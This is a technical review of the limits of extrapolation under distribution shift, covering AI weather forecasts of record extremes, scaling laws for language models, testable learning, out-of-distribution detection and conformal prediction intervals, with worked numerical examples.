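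An event can be outside the observed range for one region but within it for the training data as a whole. In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 km across. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, stayed below 33 mm. The two models appear to have learned from similar storms elsewhere rather than extrapolated from weaker ones near Dubai. The training data contained many storms of the same type with as much rain or more in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had learned from the weaker local storms. They did not retrain the models without the similar storms, so this conclusion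 is less secure than the one about cyclones.

### The dispute over record-breaking heat

Tests on real record-breaking weather seemed at first to confirm the weakness. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind in a grid cell went beyond its 1979–2017 range. Counting each grid cell separately, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Most of the AI models forecast temperature better overall than the leading European physics-based model, but the physics-based model forecast the records better than every AI model at nearly every lead time. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken.

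Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this comparison was unfair. The AI models produce a single forecast and are trained to minimize squared error, so their forecasts tend toward the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of 40 °C and an 80 percent chance of 34 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 35.2 °C. If the temperature reaches 40 °C, that forecast is nearly 5 degrees too low, even though it was based on the correct probabilities. The physics-based model instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which can include an extreme.

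The researchers therefore compared two newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts with the European centre's set of 50 physics-based forecasts. In 2022, between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts. For the two AI models, the figures were 9–17 and 11–21 percent. Three days ahead, the AI models' probabilities for record heat were 24 and 21 percent better on a standard score. The advantage was smaller when the researchers checked the forecasts against weather-station readings, and inconsistent when they used the older data set on which Zhang and colleagues had mainly relied.

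The objection weakens the evidence for a general failure to extrapolate, but averaging doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap was widest at short lead times, when possible outcomes lie close together and averaging them should matter least. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

Neither comparison isolates extrapolation as well as the cyclone experiment did, because both define records separately for each place and calendar month. For example, the hottest January noon in Madrid since 1979 counts as a record, even though the training data contain many hotter April noons there. A model can forecast such a record well by drawing on data from other months or places, as GraphCast apparently did for Dubai.

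Newer AI models forecast cyclones better, but tests haven't settled whether they can extrapolate. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI model located about 90 percent of 41 storms from 2025 more accurately than physics-based forecasts did, but underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also learned from a worldwide database of past cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. Because the database includes the strong storms of the past, these results don't show how the model would forecast a storm stronger than all of them.

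### Small AI models as a guide to large ones

Companies that train large language models face an expensive extrapolation. A single large training run can cost a fortune, so they try out their choices on small models and predict how a large one will turn out. The usual tool is a scaling law, a formula for how performance improves with the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power used in training (the "compute"). A common version is

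L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α).

Here *C* is the compute and *L* is the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. *L∞* is the floor that the loss can't go below, however much compute is used, and *A* and α are constants fitted to the small runs. If α is 0.1, using a thousand times as much compute halves the gap between *L* and *L∞*.

Researchers test scaling laws by holding back the largest models from the fit, and the results for training loss are good. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to 136 combinations of model size and compute, then predicted the loss of five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times more compute than any in the fit. The largest error was 0.66 percent. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to language models with 14 and 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in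 a model, and tested it on models 2 to 20 times larger. The typical error rose from about 5 percent within the fitted range to about 8 percent outside it.

The accuracy of an extrapolation depends on the formula and on the care taken with the small runs. *Skaling* (2026) held back 112 of the runs that used the most compute in an existing collection and found an average error of 0.6 percent for its own formula. The error of the most widely used formula was 3.9 times as large. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which is mainly about task performance, treats laws for training loss as well established. But small experiments can easily miss such a law, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. No law was visible when they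 tried only 4 training configurations at each size, but the law was accurate when they tried 256.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the error from an uncertain estimate of a scaling law's exponent, α, grows with the logarithm of the distance from the small runs. If α is off by 0.01, the predicted distance to the floor is off by about 2 percent at 10 times the compute, 5 percent at 100 times and 10 percent at 10,000 times. This slow growth helps explain why these extrapolations succeed. But the calculation holds only if the formula is right and the floor is known. A change in the training data or method can change the curve itself, and a developer's largest model often differs from the small ones in both.

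### Why predicting the loss is not enough

Users care whether a model can write a working program or answer a medical question, which loss doesn't directly measure. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as training loss fell on only 18 of them (39 percent). Performance on the others got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

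Small changes in the set-up also changed the pattern. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another comparison, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which training data looked better. The 39 percent comes from a single collection of models and could differ for other models, but it is enough to show that a good forecast of the loss doesn't guarantee a good forecast of performance on the task.

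A smooth improvement can look like a jump when a task has many steps. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90 percent per step, it completes the task 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step, it does so 90 percent of the time. On a test of 100 such tasks, a small model at 30 percent per step and another at 50 percent would probably both score zero, so their scores would contain almost no information about how fast the models are improving.

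*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this problem by giving the models varying amounts of help. In the ten-step example, supplying half the steps would raise the second model's success rate from 0.1 to about 3 percent, and differences between small models would begin to show. The researchers fit one formula to the combined effects of help and model size, then use it to predict performance without help. In one test, the models used for fitting had 5,600 times less compute than the largest model and scored near zero unaided. The formula predicted the larger models' performance well, whereas a formula fitted only to the unaided scores predicted performance that was too high. The method extrapolates from usable data instead of near-zero scores, but it still assumes that help and size will keep combining in the same way.

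*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing extrapolation methods, sets its target at 20 times the largest compute used for fitting, within a range where the true results are known. It scores only predictions of the loss, because performance on tasks is too unpredictable. This allows a clean comparison of methods, but developers who worry about dangerous abilities need forecasts of task performance, which the benchmark leaves out.

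### Track records across many cases

A single far-end test shows whether one pattern held over one step. Researchers can also repeat the test across many similar cases to measure how often and by how much an extrapolation method is wrong.

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond did this for technology in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using historical costs for 53 technologies. They went back to past dates, forecast each cost from the data available at the time, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Their method assumes that the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount each year plus random noise. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of *K* and is independent from year to year, a simplification that their full version drops. If the forecaster has *m* past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is

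K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from the noise in the years ahead. The second comes from the error in estimating the yearly trend. That error has a variance of K²/m and is multiplied by the τ years of the forecast. With ten years of data and noise of about 10 percent a year, the typical error is a factor of 1.6 for a ten-year forecast and 2.2 for a twenty-year forecast.

When Farmer and Lafond scaled the errors in this way, the results for different technologies and time spans followed nearly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore attach a tested margin of error to a new forecast, such as one for the cost of solar panels, without knowing why solar panels get cheaper. The forecaster has to assume that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, but no longer that this particular trend will continue.

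*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI. It trains a network on the histories of many publicly available models to learn how accuracy on tasks usually develops, instead of choosing a formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped formula, and it also worked on kinds of models and tasks that were missing from its training data. This is encouraging about tasks in general, but a developer worried about one dangerous ability can't tell from an average over 66 tasks whether the network would predict that ability well.

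The hard part is deciding which old cases are comparable to the new one. Long price records exist mostly for technologies that survived, so they may make progress look steadier than it is. The cases may also not be very independent, because a war or an oil crisis can cause errors in many forecasts at once. And a forecaster may know of a relevant difference between the new case and the old ones. For example, if raw materials already make up most of a product's price, its cost can't keep falling as it did when most of the price was labour, even if the costs of other products kept falling.

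A ten-year cost forecast can be compared with many earlier ten-year forecasts. The largest AI model ever trained and the strongest cyclone ever to form are, by definition, at the extremes of their groups, and METR's time horizons form a single trend with no group of similar trends to compare it with. In such cases, a track record shows how well the method predicted smaller steps from smaller starting points. Forecasters must use knowledge of the system to argue whether the next step is comparable to those earlier ones.

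## Can new inputs reveal trouble before any outcomes are known?

A held-back test uses no information from the new conditions, but analysts often have some, because inputs usually arrive before outcomes. A hospital with a new scanner has thousands of images within weeks, but its doctors may need months to confirm the diagnoses. Google had its search counts before the official flu figures. Statisticians call inputs without outcomes unlabelled data.

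New inputs alone can show that the mix of inputs has changed. Predicting how well a model will do on them also requires an assumption about how inputs and outcomes are related.

### Two error rates for the same patients

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows when unlabelled data are enough to determine a classifier's accuracy. Suppose an analyst knows everything about the old conditions and the exact mix of new inputs. The analyst can calculate the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if these facts, together with assumptions about the shift, leave just one possible rule linking inputs to outcomes.

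To see why, suppose that two rules remain possible and that they give some patients different chances of having flu. A classifier that diagnoses flu exactly when the first rule gives a higher chance than the second does is more accurate if the first rule is true than if the second is. The analyst doesn't know which rule is true, so they can't know the classifier's accuracy.

The difference can be large, as it is for the clinic that diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever. Suppose the share of its patients with a fever has risen from 20 to 50 percent, and nobody knows yet who has flu. If this is a covariate shift, the clinic's error rate is 25 percent, as in the earlier example.

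But if there is an epidemic of the same flu, the share of flu patients who develop a fever stays the same, an assumption called label shift. In the old data, 60 percent of patients with flu had a fever, as did 10 percent of those without. For half of the new patients to have a fever, 80 percent of all new patients must have flu. The clinic then misses 40 percent of the flu cases and wrongly diagnoses 10 percent of the other patients, so it misdiagnoses 32 + 2 = 34 percent of all new patients.

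The thermometer readings are the same in both cases, so a method that correctly gives 25 percent under covariate shift gives the wrong answer under label shift. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Their version of covariate shift also requires every new input to lie within the old support, so it doesn't cover strict extrapolation, such as predictions for the clinic's first infants.

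### An algorithm that can refuse

The Ben-David bound also uses unlabelled data, but the known ways of calculating its divergence term took exponential time even for simple rules with many inputs. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed an easier task. Their algorithm receives old cases with outcomes and new inputs without them. It then either rejects the new inputs or accepts them and supplies a classifier. It has to meet two requirements, each with high probability:

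- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the classifier's error on the new cases is below a stated limit.
- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, the algorithm accepts.

Completeness rules out an algorithm that always rejects, which would be sound but useless. The researchers assume nothing about how the new inputs are distributed.

Suppose a model has one input, the load on a machine part, and the part breaks when the load exceeds some cut-off. In tests, every part with a load of 0.48 or less survived, and every part with a load of 0.52 or more broke. The cut-off must lie between these values, and the model puts it at 0.50. Of 1,000 new loads, 10 fall between 0.48 and 0.52. If the same cut-off still applies to every part, the model is right about the other 990, so it is wrong about at most 1 percent of these parts. After allowing for chance in the sample,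 the limit on the error rate for future parts is about 1.8 percent. If 300 of the loads had fallen in the gap, the algorithm would have rejected them, because the test data don't show whether parts break at those loads.

The limit would hold wherever the other 990 loads were, even if they were all at 5, far beyond anything in the tests. This depends on a continuation assumption, namely that one cut-off governs every load.

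Suppose that the manufacturer starts reinforcing parts meant for loads above 0.9, so that they no longer break, and that 20 percent of the new loads are in this range. The gap still contains only 1 percent of the loads, so the algorithm accepts, but the model is wrong about a fifth of the parts. A million more loads would not reveal the change, but the outcomes for 20 randomly chosen parts would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one such error.

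Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid the problem. To be complete, such an algorithm must accept whenever the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, even if every outcome has reversed. When no rule is perfect in both conditions, their error limit therefore includes a multiple of λ, the lowest combined error any single rule can achieve across the two. Nobody can measure λ without new outcomes.

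### Rules with many inputs

The gap between 0.48 and 0.52 is a simple example of a disagreement region, the set of inputs for which rules that still fit the old data give different answers. With more inputs, the algorithm estimates the boundary between the two outcomes, works out where else it could lie, and counts the new inputs in that zone. Klivans and colleagues show that this is fast when the old inputs follow a bell curve and the boundary is flat and passes through the centre of the data.

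The disagreement region can be too large to be useful when the boundary may lie far from the centre of the data. Suppose a part breaks only under some extreme combination of 50 different stresses, and none of the 10,000 parts in the old data broke. The data then don't reveal which combination is dangerous, so almost any unusual input could be on the wrong side of the boundary.

The researchers' other test is moment matching. Moments are the averages of the inputs, their squares, their pairwise products, and so on up to a chosen degree. The algorithm rejects if any moment differs noticeably between the old and new inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the old outcomes and uses the polynomial's sign to make predictions.

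This works for rules that always lie between two polynomials whose values are close on average over the old inputs. The squared difference between the two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, the two polynomials are also close on average over the new inputs, and the rule is still between them. A fitted polynomial that was close to the rule on the old inputs therefore stays close to it on the new ones. In the example with 50 stresses, matching moments would show that few of the new inputs are extreme in any direction, so "no break" would remain a safe prediction for nearly all of them.

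The cost rises steeply with the degree. With 100 inputs there are about 5,000 moments up to degree 2 and 4.6 million up to degree 4. For some kinds of rule, no test of any design is practical. A rule for yes-or-no inputs is monotone if changing a "no" to a "yes" never turns a prediction of danger into one of safety. Doctors assume this when they believe that an extra risk factor never makes a patient safer. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for a large enough number of inputs *d*, certifying such rules to within 10 percent error takes at least

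2^(0.04d)

old cases, or as many new inputs. With 1,000 inputs this formula gives about a trillion. The same limit applies to rules that predict danger inside a convex region, one without dents or holes. Learning either kind of rule is much faster when nobody has to allow for a shift. For a single input the monotone assumption is easy to use, as with the O-rings and temperature, but with hundreds of inputs it is too weak to certify anything.

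### Tolerance, neural networks and multiaccuracy

The first algorithms rejected new inputs too readily. For inputs that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average fourth power is 3. If one input in 10,000 lies 20 standard deviations from the centre, the average rises to about 19, and moment matching fails although almost nothing has changed. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) replaces moment matching with algorithms that remove outliers, then check that the average squares of polynomials have not become much larger. These algorithms accept moderate shifts, up to a size proportional to the permitted error.

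Goel and colleagues also give algorithms that abstain on individual inputs instead of rejecting the whole set. In the example with one load, such an algorithm could decline to predict between 0.48 and 0.52 and answer everywhere else. It limits both the share of new cases it gets wrong and the share of cases like the old ones on which it abstains. When no rule is perfect, these aims conflict, because halving the permitted abstention rate doubles the part of the error limit that depends on λ.

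*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from yes-or-no predictions to numerical ones, and to rules that a neural network can represent. Its algorithm is fast for networks with one hidden layer and a standard smooth response, if the old inputs stay within fixed bounds and meet a further technical condition. For a more general class of networks, the bound on running time has an exponent that doubles with each added layer. The algorithm also requires some limit on how extreme the new outcomes can be, and the paper proves that any algorithm for this task needs one. The algorithm fits its own predictor with a form of polynomial regression, so it cannot certify a large network that a company has already trained.

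The newest version, from November 2026, tightens the error limit. Suppose that the best available rule errs on 10 percent of the old cases and that nothing has changed. Then λ is 20 percent, because it adds the old and new errors together. The standard guarantee was λ plus the best rule's old error, or 30 percent. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the second term and so lowers the limit to 20 percent. The method scores a predictor *h* by its shift multiaccuracy error,

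max [share of new inputs on which *h* and *f* disagree − error of *f* on old cases],

taken over all rules *f* in the class. The idea is that any rule that did well on the old cases might be the true one, so *h* should not depart from it too often. Suppose that some rule errs on 5 percent of old cases and that *h* disagrees with it on 12 percent of new inputs. The difference is 7 points. If no other rule gives a larger one, the error of *h* in the new conditions is at most λ plus 7 percent.

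The proof resembles that of the Ben-David bound. Let *f\** be the rule that achieves λ. In the new conditions, *h* disagrees with *f\** at most 7 points more often than *f\** was wrong on the old cases. Adding the error of *f\** in the new conditions gives the limit.

An analyst can calculate the score without new outcomes. Stavropoulos shows that for some pattern of outcomes the error comes arbitrarily close to the limit, so the same information can't give a tighter limit. But the limit still includes λ. The paper also finds a new minimum running time. For flat boundaries and bell-curve inputs, a broad family of standard algorithms needs time of at least *d* raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted excess error. Halving ε therefore roughly squares this minimum.

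### Estimating accuracy from confidence

For large models, people mostly use methods without guarantees. Many of these rely on the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Garg and colleagues proposed a simple version. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of held-out cases. The analyst finds the confidence level that 90 percent of those cases exceed, say 0.7. If only 75 percent of the new inputs exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy on them is 75 percent. On a range of image and text data, the method's estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

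Their theorem implies that the method must fail on some shifts. In the clinic's concept shift, for example, the thermometer readings stayed the same, so a method that uses only the readings would still estimate an error of 16 percent when the actual error was 24 percent.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of this general kind on 29 data sets, using 1,444 trained models. Most of the methods ranked performance well when the shift was artificial, such as blur or noise added to images. They generally failed when the shift was natural, such as a change of camera location, region or patient group. A hospital with a new scanner or new patients faces this second kind of shift. Earlier studies had mostly tested the methods on artificial shifts, which is why the methods had looked better.

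The likely reason is that the methods take all their evidence from the model under examination. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a shift biases that model's predictions, making evidence drawn from them unreliable when it matters most. It adds evidence from a large general-purpose model, which should help when the two models make different mistakes, but not when both learned the same outdated rule. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's raw scores, which hold more information than the probabilities calculated from them, but its evidence about the new inputs still comes from only that model.

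Rising confidence can reflect real progress on familiar data and still be a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed a model through its training. On familiar data, the model became more confident as it became more accurate. But the version with the highest accuracy on unfamiliar data had one of the worst scores there on perplexity, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

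### When the better model does worse

Another approach is to plot many models' accuracy in the old conditions against their accuracy in the new ones. The points often lie close to a straight line. If accuracy along that line is always 12 points lower in the new conditions, a model with 90 percent accuracy on old data should reach 78 percent on new data. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that analysts judge such a line by its R².

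Fitting the line requires outcomes from the new conditions for at least some models. A variant instead measures how often pairs of models agree, which requires no outcomes, and assumes that agreement and accuracy follow the same line. Yu and colleagues included this variant among the ten methods they tested.

The line relating accuracy on old data to accuracy on new data can also slope downward. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on pictures of coloured digits in which the colour was a clue to the answer and some of the labels were wrong. In the new test, the labels were correct and the colour was a weaker clue. Models that did better on the old data also did better in the new test when few of the old labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. The same reversal appeared in a collection of satellite images with wrong labels, but not when training stopped before the models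 had memorised those labels. When this reversal occurs, someone who uses the old scores to pick a model will tend to pick a bad one.

Success under one shift is weak evidence of success under the next. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that there is no reason in advance to expect a language model that does well on one unfamiliar test to do well on another. Scores on two such tests can rise together just because both depend on how good the model is at the original task. The paper controls for performance on the original task before comparing the scores, and anyone who relies on a line fitted to an earlier shift should do the same.

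### What detectors of unfamiliar inputs detect

A more modest aim is to flag inputs unlike the training data so that a person can review them. Most detectors use a model already trained for another task. Some check whether the model assigns low confidence to its answer. Others check whether the input's features, meaning the model's internal description of it, are far from those of the training data.

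Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither check establishes whether an input is unfamiliar. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the features that distinguish dogs from cats. The model may also be unsure about a blurred picture of a cat, even though blurred cats were common in its training data.

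In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The model had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two largely overlapped. A detector based on those features scored 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random dog image as less familiar than a random image from the training classes.

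They then tested whether a better detector could solve the problem. Even a classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the two by their features. Keeping only the most useful features improved a standard detector by over 10 points on average, but finding those features required the unfamiliar images. The best features for one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at recognising other kinds. Larger models and more training data didn't remove the difficulty. This is strong evidence against a general-purpose detector, though a detector may still work well for a fault that engineers can describe in advance.

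Three papers support this view. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the best layer of a network for detecting one kind of image defect can be the worst for another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image models and found that detection at first improved with accuracy on the original task, then got worse among the most accurate models. In October, *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found that a method's apparent improvement in detection arose because it had learned to recognise particular data sets instead of unfamiliarity. Fitting the method to more data sets reduced this inflation of the results, which was still falling at the largest number of data sets the two benchmarks allowed.

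Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not measure a model's accuracy. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained 50 versions of a classifier for radar images and compared each version's accuracy with the share of inputs identified as similar to its training data. The two were significantly correlated on only one of four data sets, and that correlation was weak.

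In the machine-parts example, a load of 0.50 is in the middle of the tested range, so a detector would pass it, but the old data aren't enough to determine whether the part will break. The detector would flag a load of 5 because it is far outside the range, even though the model's prediction for that part is certain to be right if one cut-off applies to all loads.

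## How reliable are uncertainty estimates outside the data?

Many models attach an interval to each prediction, such as "20, give or take 4". If the interval always widened enough where the model was likely to be wrong, people could extrapolate safely by checking its width. The usual measure of success is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. A 95 percent interval should have 95 percent coverage and also be narrow enough to guide a decision.

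### The interval around a straight line

The textbook case is a straight line fitted to *n* measurements. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a statistics course, gives the interval for a new measurement at the input x_h as

ŷ ± t·√[MSE·(1 + 1/n + (x_h − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)].

Here ŷ is the line's prediction, x̄ is the average of the measured inputs, and MSE is roughly the average squared distance of the measurements from the line. The multiplier *t* depends on the chosen coverage and *n*.

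The 1 in the inner brackets allows for noise in the new measurement, and 1/n allows for error in the height of the line at the centre of the data. The last term allows for error in the slope. A fitted line pivots around the centre of its data, so a slightly wrong slope adds little error to predictions near the centre and more further away.

Suppose someone fits a straight line to one measurement at each whole number from 0 to 10, and the mean squared error is 1. The 95 percent prediction interval is ±2.4 at the centre, ±2.6 at *x* = 10 and ±4.0 at *x* = 20. The interval widens outside the data, but its width at 20 is right only if the relationship is still linear there.

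If the true curve is *x* + 0.02*x*², it differs from the best straight line by at most 0.3 at the measured inputs, which is too little to detect with so few noisy measurements. At *x* = 20 it is 4.3 above the line, just outside the interval. Taking 100 measurements at each input would narrow the interval at 20 to about ±2.0, even though none of them would be near 20. The extra measurements would reveal this bend, but they would not reveal that a curve levels off after 10 if it follows a straight line until then.

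Pfister and Bühlmann illustrate the problem with two simulated data sets, one from a straight line and one from a curve. A line fitted to each has almost the same typical error, 0.31 and 0.30, but extrapolates well only for the first. An extra error term for the model's flaws has the same weakness if analysts fit that term to past gaps between model and data.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, produces intervals without assuming that the model is right. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe a fast version that sets some cases aside for calibration. With 99 such cases and a target of 90 percent, it works as follows:

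1. Fit any model to the rest of the data.
2. Use the model to predict the 99 calibration cases, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and find the 90th smallest, say 6.
4. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus 6.

The interval contains the true value if the new error is among the 90 smallest of all 100 errors. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so this happens at least 90 percent of the time. The proof uses exchangeability only at this step, but the guarantee depends on it. A case from outside the observed range may well have the largest error of the 100, and the other 99 errors don't limit how large that error can be.

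The proof doesn't require a good model, but a bad one has large calibration errors and therefore wide intervals. Huang (2026) notes in the doctoral thesis *Foundations of Reliable Inference* that the results tend to be uninformative when the underlying model is poor. The guarantee is also an average over all new cases. If 80 percent of cases are easy and the intervals always cover them, overall coverage can be 90 percent even when the intervals cover only half of the difficult cases.

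### Reweighting the old cases

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift by giving more weight to old cases that are common in the new conditions. Suppose that 80 percent of a machine's past use was in mild weather and 20 percent in the cold, and that future use will be half and half. The 99 calibration cases comprise 80 mild ones and 19 cold ones. The weight of a case is the probability of its weather in the new conditions divided by the probability in the old ones:

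- for mild weather, 0.5/0.8 = 0.625
- for cold weather, 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

A new case in the cold also gets a weight of 2.5, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. The weights total 50 + 47.5 + 2.5 = 100. The analyst starts with the smallest error and adds up weights until they reach 90, instead of counting to the 90th smallest error. Each cold case counts four times as much as a mild one, so if the machine's errors are larger in the cold, the interval becomes wider.

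Tibshirani and colleagues tested conformal prediction intervals with a target coverage of 90 percent on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2 percent of randomly chosen test cases but only 82.2 percent when the researchers skewed the mix of inputs. Reweighting brought coverage back to 90.8 percent, but the researchers knew the correct weights because they had created the shift themselves.

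Coverage also varied more between trials, because reweighting makes the result depend on fewer cases. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as (Σw)²/Σw². By this rule, the 99 cases in the weather example are equivalent to about 63 equally weighted ones.

The method breaks down as comparable old cases become rare. If only 1 percent of past use was in the cold, and one of the 99 calibration cases comes from it, the weight of a cold case rises to 50. A new cold case then carries a third of the total weight. Its error counts as infinite, so the finite errors can never reach 90 percent of the weight, and only an infinitely wide interval satisfies the guarantee. In practice, the method gives no usable prediction. If the machine has never run in the cold, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that every input possible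 in the new conditions was also possible in the old ones.

Weighting by the mix of inputs also requires that the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same strategy for label shift but bases the weights on the mix of outcomes. The analyst therefore has to know which kind of shift has occurred, and could not tell from the fever clinic's thermometer readings because they were the same under both.

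### Twelve methods beyond their training range

A recent benchmark tested how such intervals perform when engineers extrapolate. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, applied 12 methods to seven public data sets, each time aiming for 95 percent coverage. They tested each method under three conditions. The first was an ordinary random split. In the "soft shift", test cases were mostly from one end of the data but still overlapped with the training cases. The "hard shift" tested the methods on conditions missing from the training data:

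| Predicted quantity | Training data | Hard-shift test | Abstentions by the weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days old | 97% |
| Heating needs of buildings | Up to 25% glazing | 40% glazing | 100% |
| Output of a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours | 95% |
| Water resistance of yachts | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 100% |
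| Wear in a ship's gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24–27 knots | 100% |
| Remaining life of jet engines | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults | 37% |
| Carbon monoxide, from a cheap sensor | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 68% |

The first five tests are extrapolations in the strict sense. In the last two, the inputs mostly stay within their old range, but the rule linking them to the outcome changes.

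On random splits, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6 percent of test cases in every data set. Under the soft shift, average coverage fell only modestly for most methods, but some subgroups had lower coverage than the average. Ordinary conformal intervals of constant width covered 89 percent of cases overall and 79 percent in the worst subgroup. In three of the data sets, the subgroups were bands of age or speed, so the worst subgroup could be the one furthest from the training data.

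Under the hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 percent for the 11 methods that always give an interval. On the five strict extrapolations, it averaged 46 percent, and individual results ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers found no systematic difference in quality between the methods, but they could easily have missed one with only seven data sets.

Intervals can fail when a model predicts a constant outside the data, as decision trees do beyond their last split. For the buildings, two tree-based methods predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre at 40 percent glazing, the value they had learned at 25 percent. The observed average had risen to 25.4, but their intervals hadn't moved. Coverage was between 2 and 4 percent for all the tree-based methods that produced a result. Conformal calibration didn't help, because it adjusted the intervals by an amount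 learned where the predictions were good.

Gaussian processes, another family of methods, widen their intervals with distance from the data. How fast the intervals widen depends on the kernel, a formula the analyst chooses. On the ship data, the intervals from one kernel covered every test case but were twice as wide as the entire range of the predicted quantity. When the researchers chose the kernel by its performance on old data, coverage fell to 80 percent on the ship data and rose from 8 to 48 percent on the buildings.

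More generally, improvements from tuning a method on old data carried over to random splits and to the soft shift, but not to the hard shift. The correlation between improvement in validation and in the test was 0.33 for random splits, 0.40 for the soft shift and 0.04 for the hard shift.

The twelfth method, a weighted conformal one, abstained on an average of 98 percent of cases in the five strict extrapolations and 85 percent across all seven data sets. It abstained mainly because the effective sample was small, not because it estimated the weights badly. In a test under the soft shift, where the researchers could calculate the exact weights, it abstained slightly more often with those than with its own estimates.

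Even this caution was not fully reliable. On the concrete data, the method answered about eight cases per run, and its intervals covered only 67 percent of them. They covered 97 percent of the answered cases for the jet engines and 95 percent for the sensor, but the method had no guarantee there because reweighting the inputs can't correct a change in the rule.

The jet engine data also show that exchangeability can fail without any extrapolation. Each engine contributes many measurements, so when the researchers drew calibration cases at random from all the measurements, some came from engines in the model's training data. Those cases were easier to predict than cases from a new engine, so the intervals were too narrow and coverage fell by 2 to 6 points. Setting aside whole engines for calibration avoided this.

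The range from 40 to 75 percent depends on these seven data sets and on where the researchers split each one. Three of the sets come from simulators, and a less severe split would probably have given higher coverage. But regardless of these choices, Lawal and colleagues point out, no method that learns only from the old data can guarantee coverage where those data contain no comparable cases.

### Thresholds that mostly transferred

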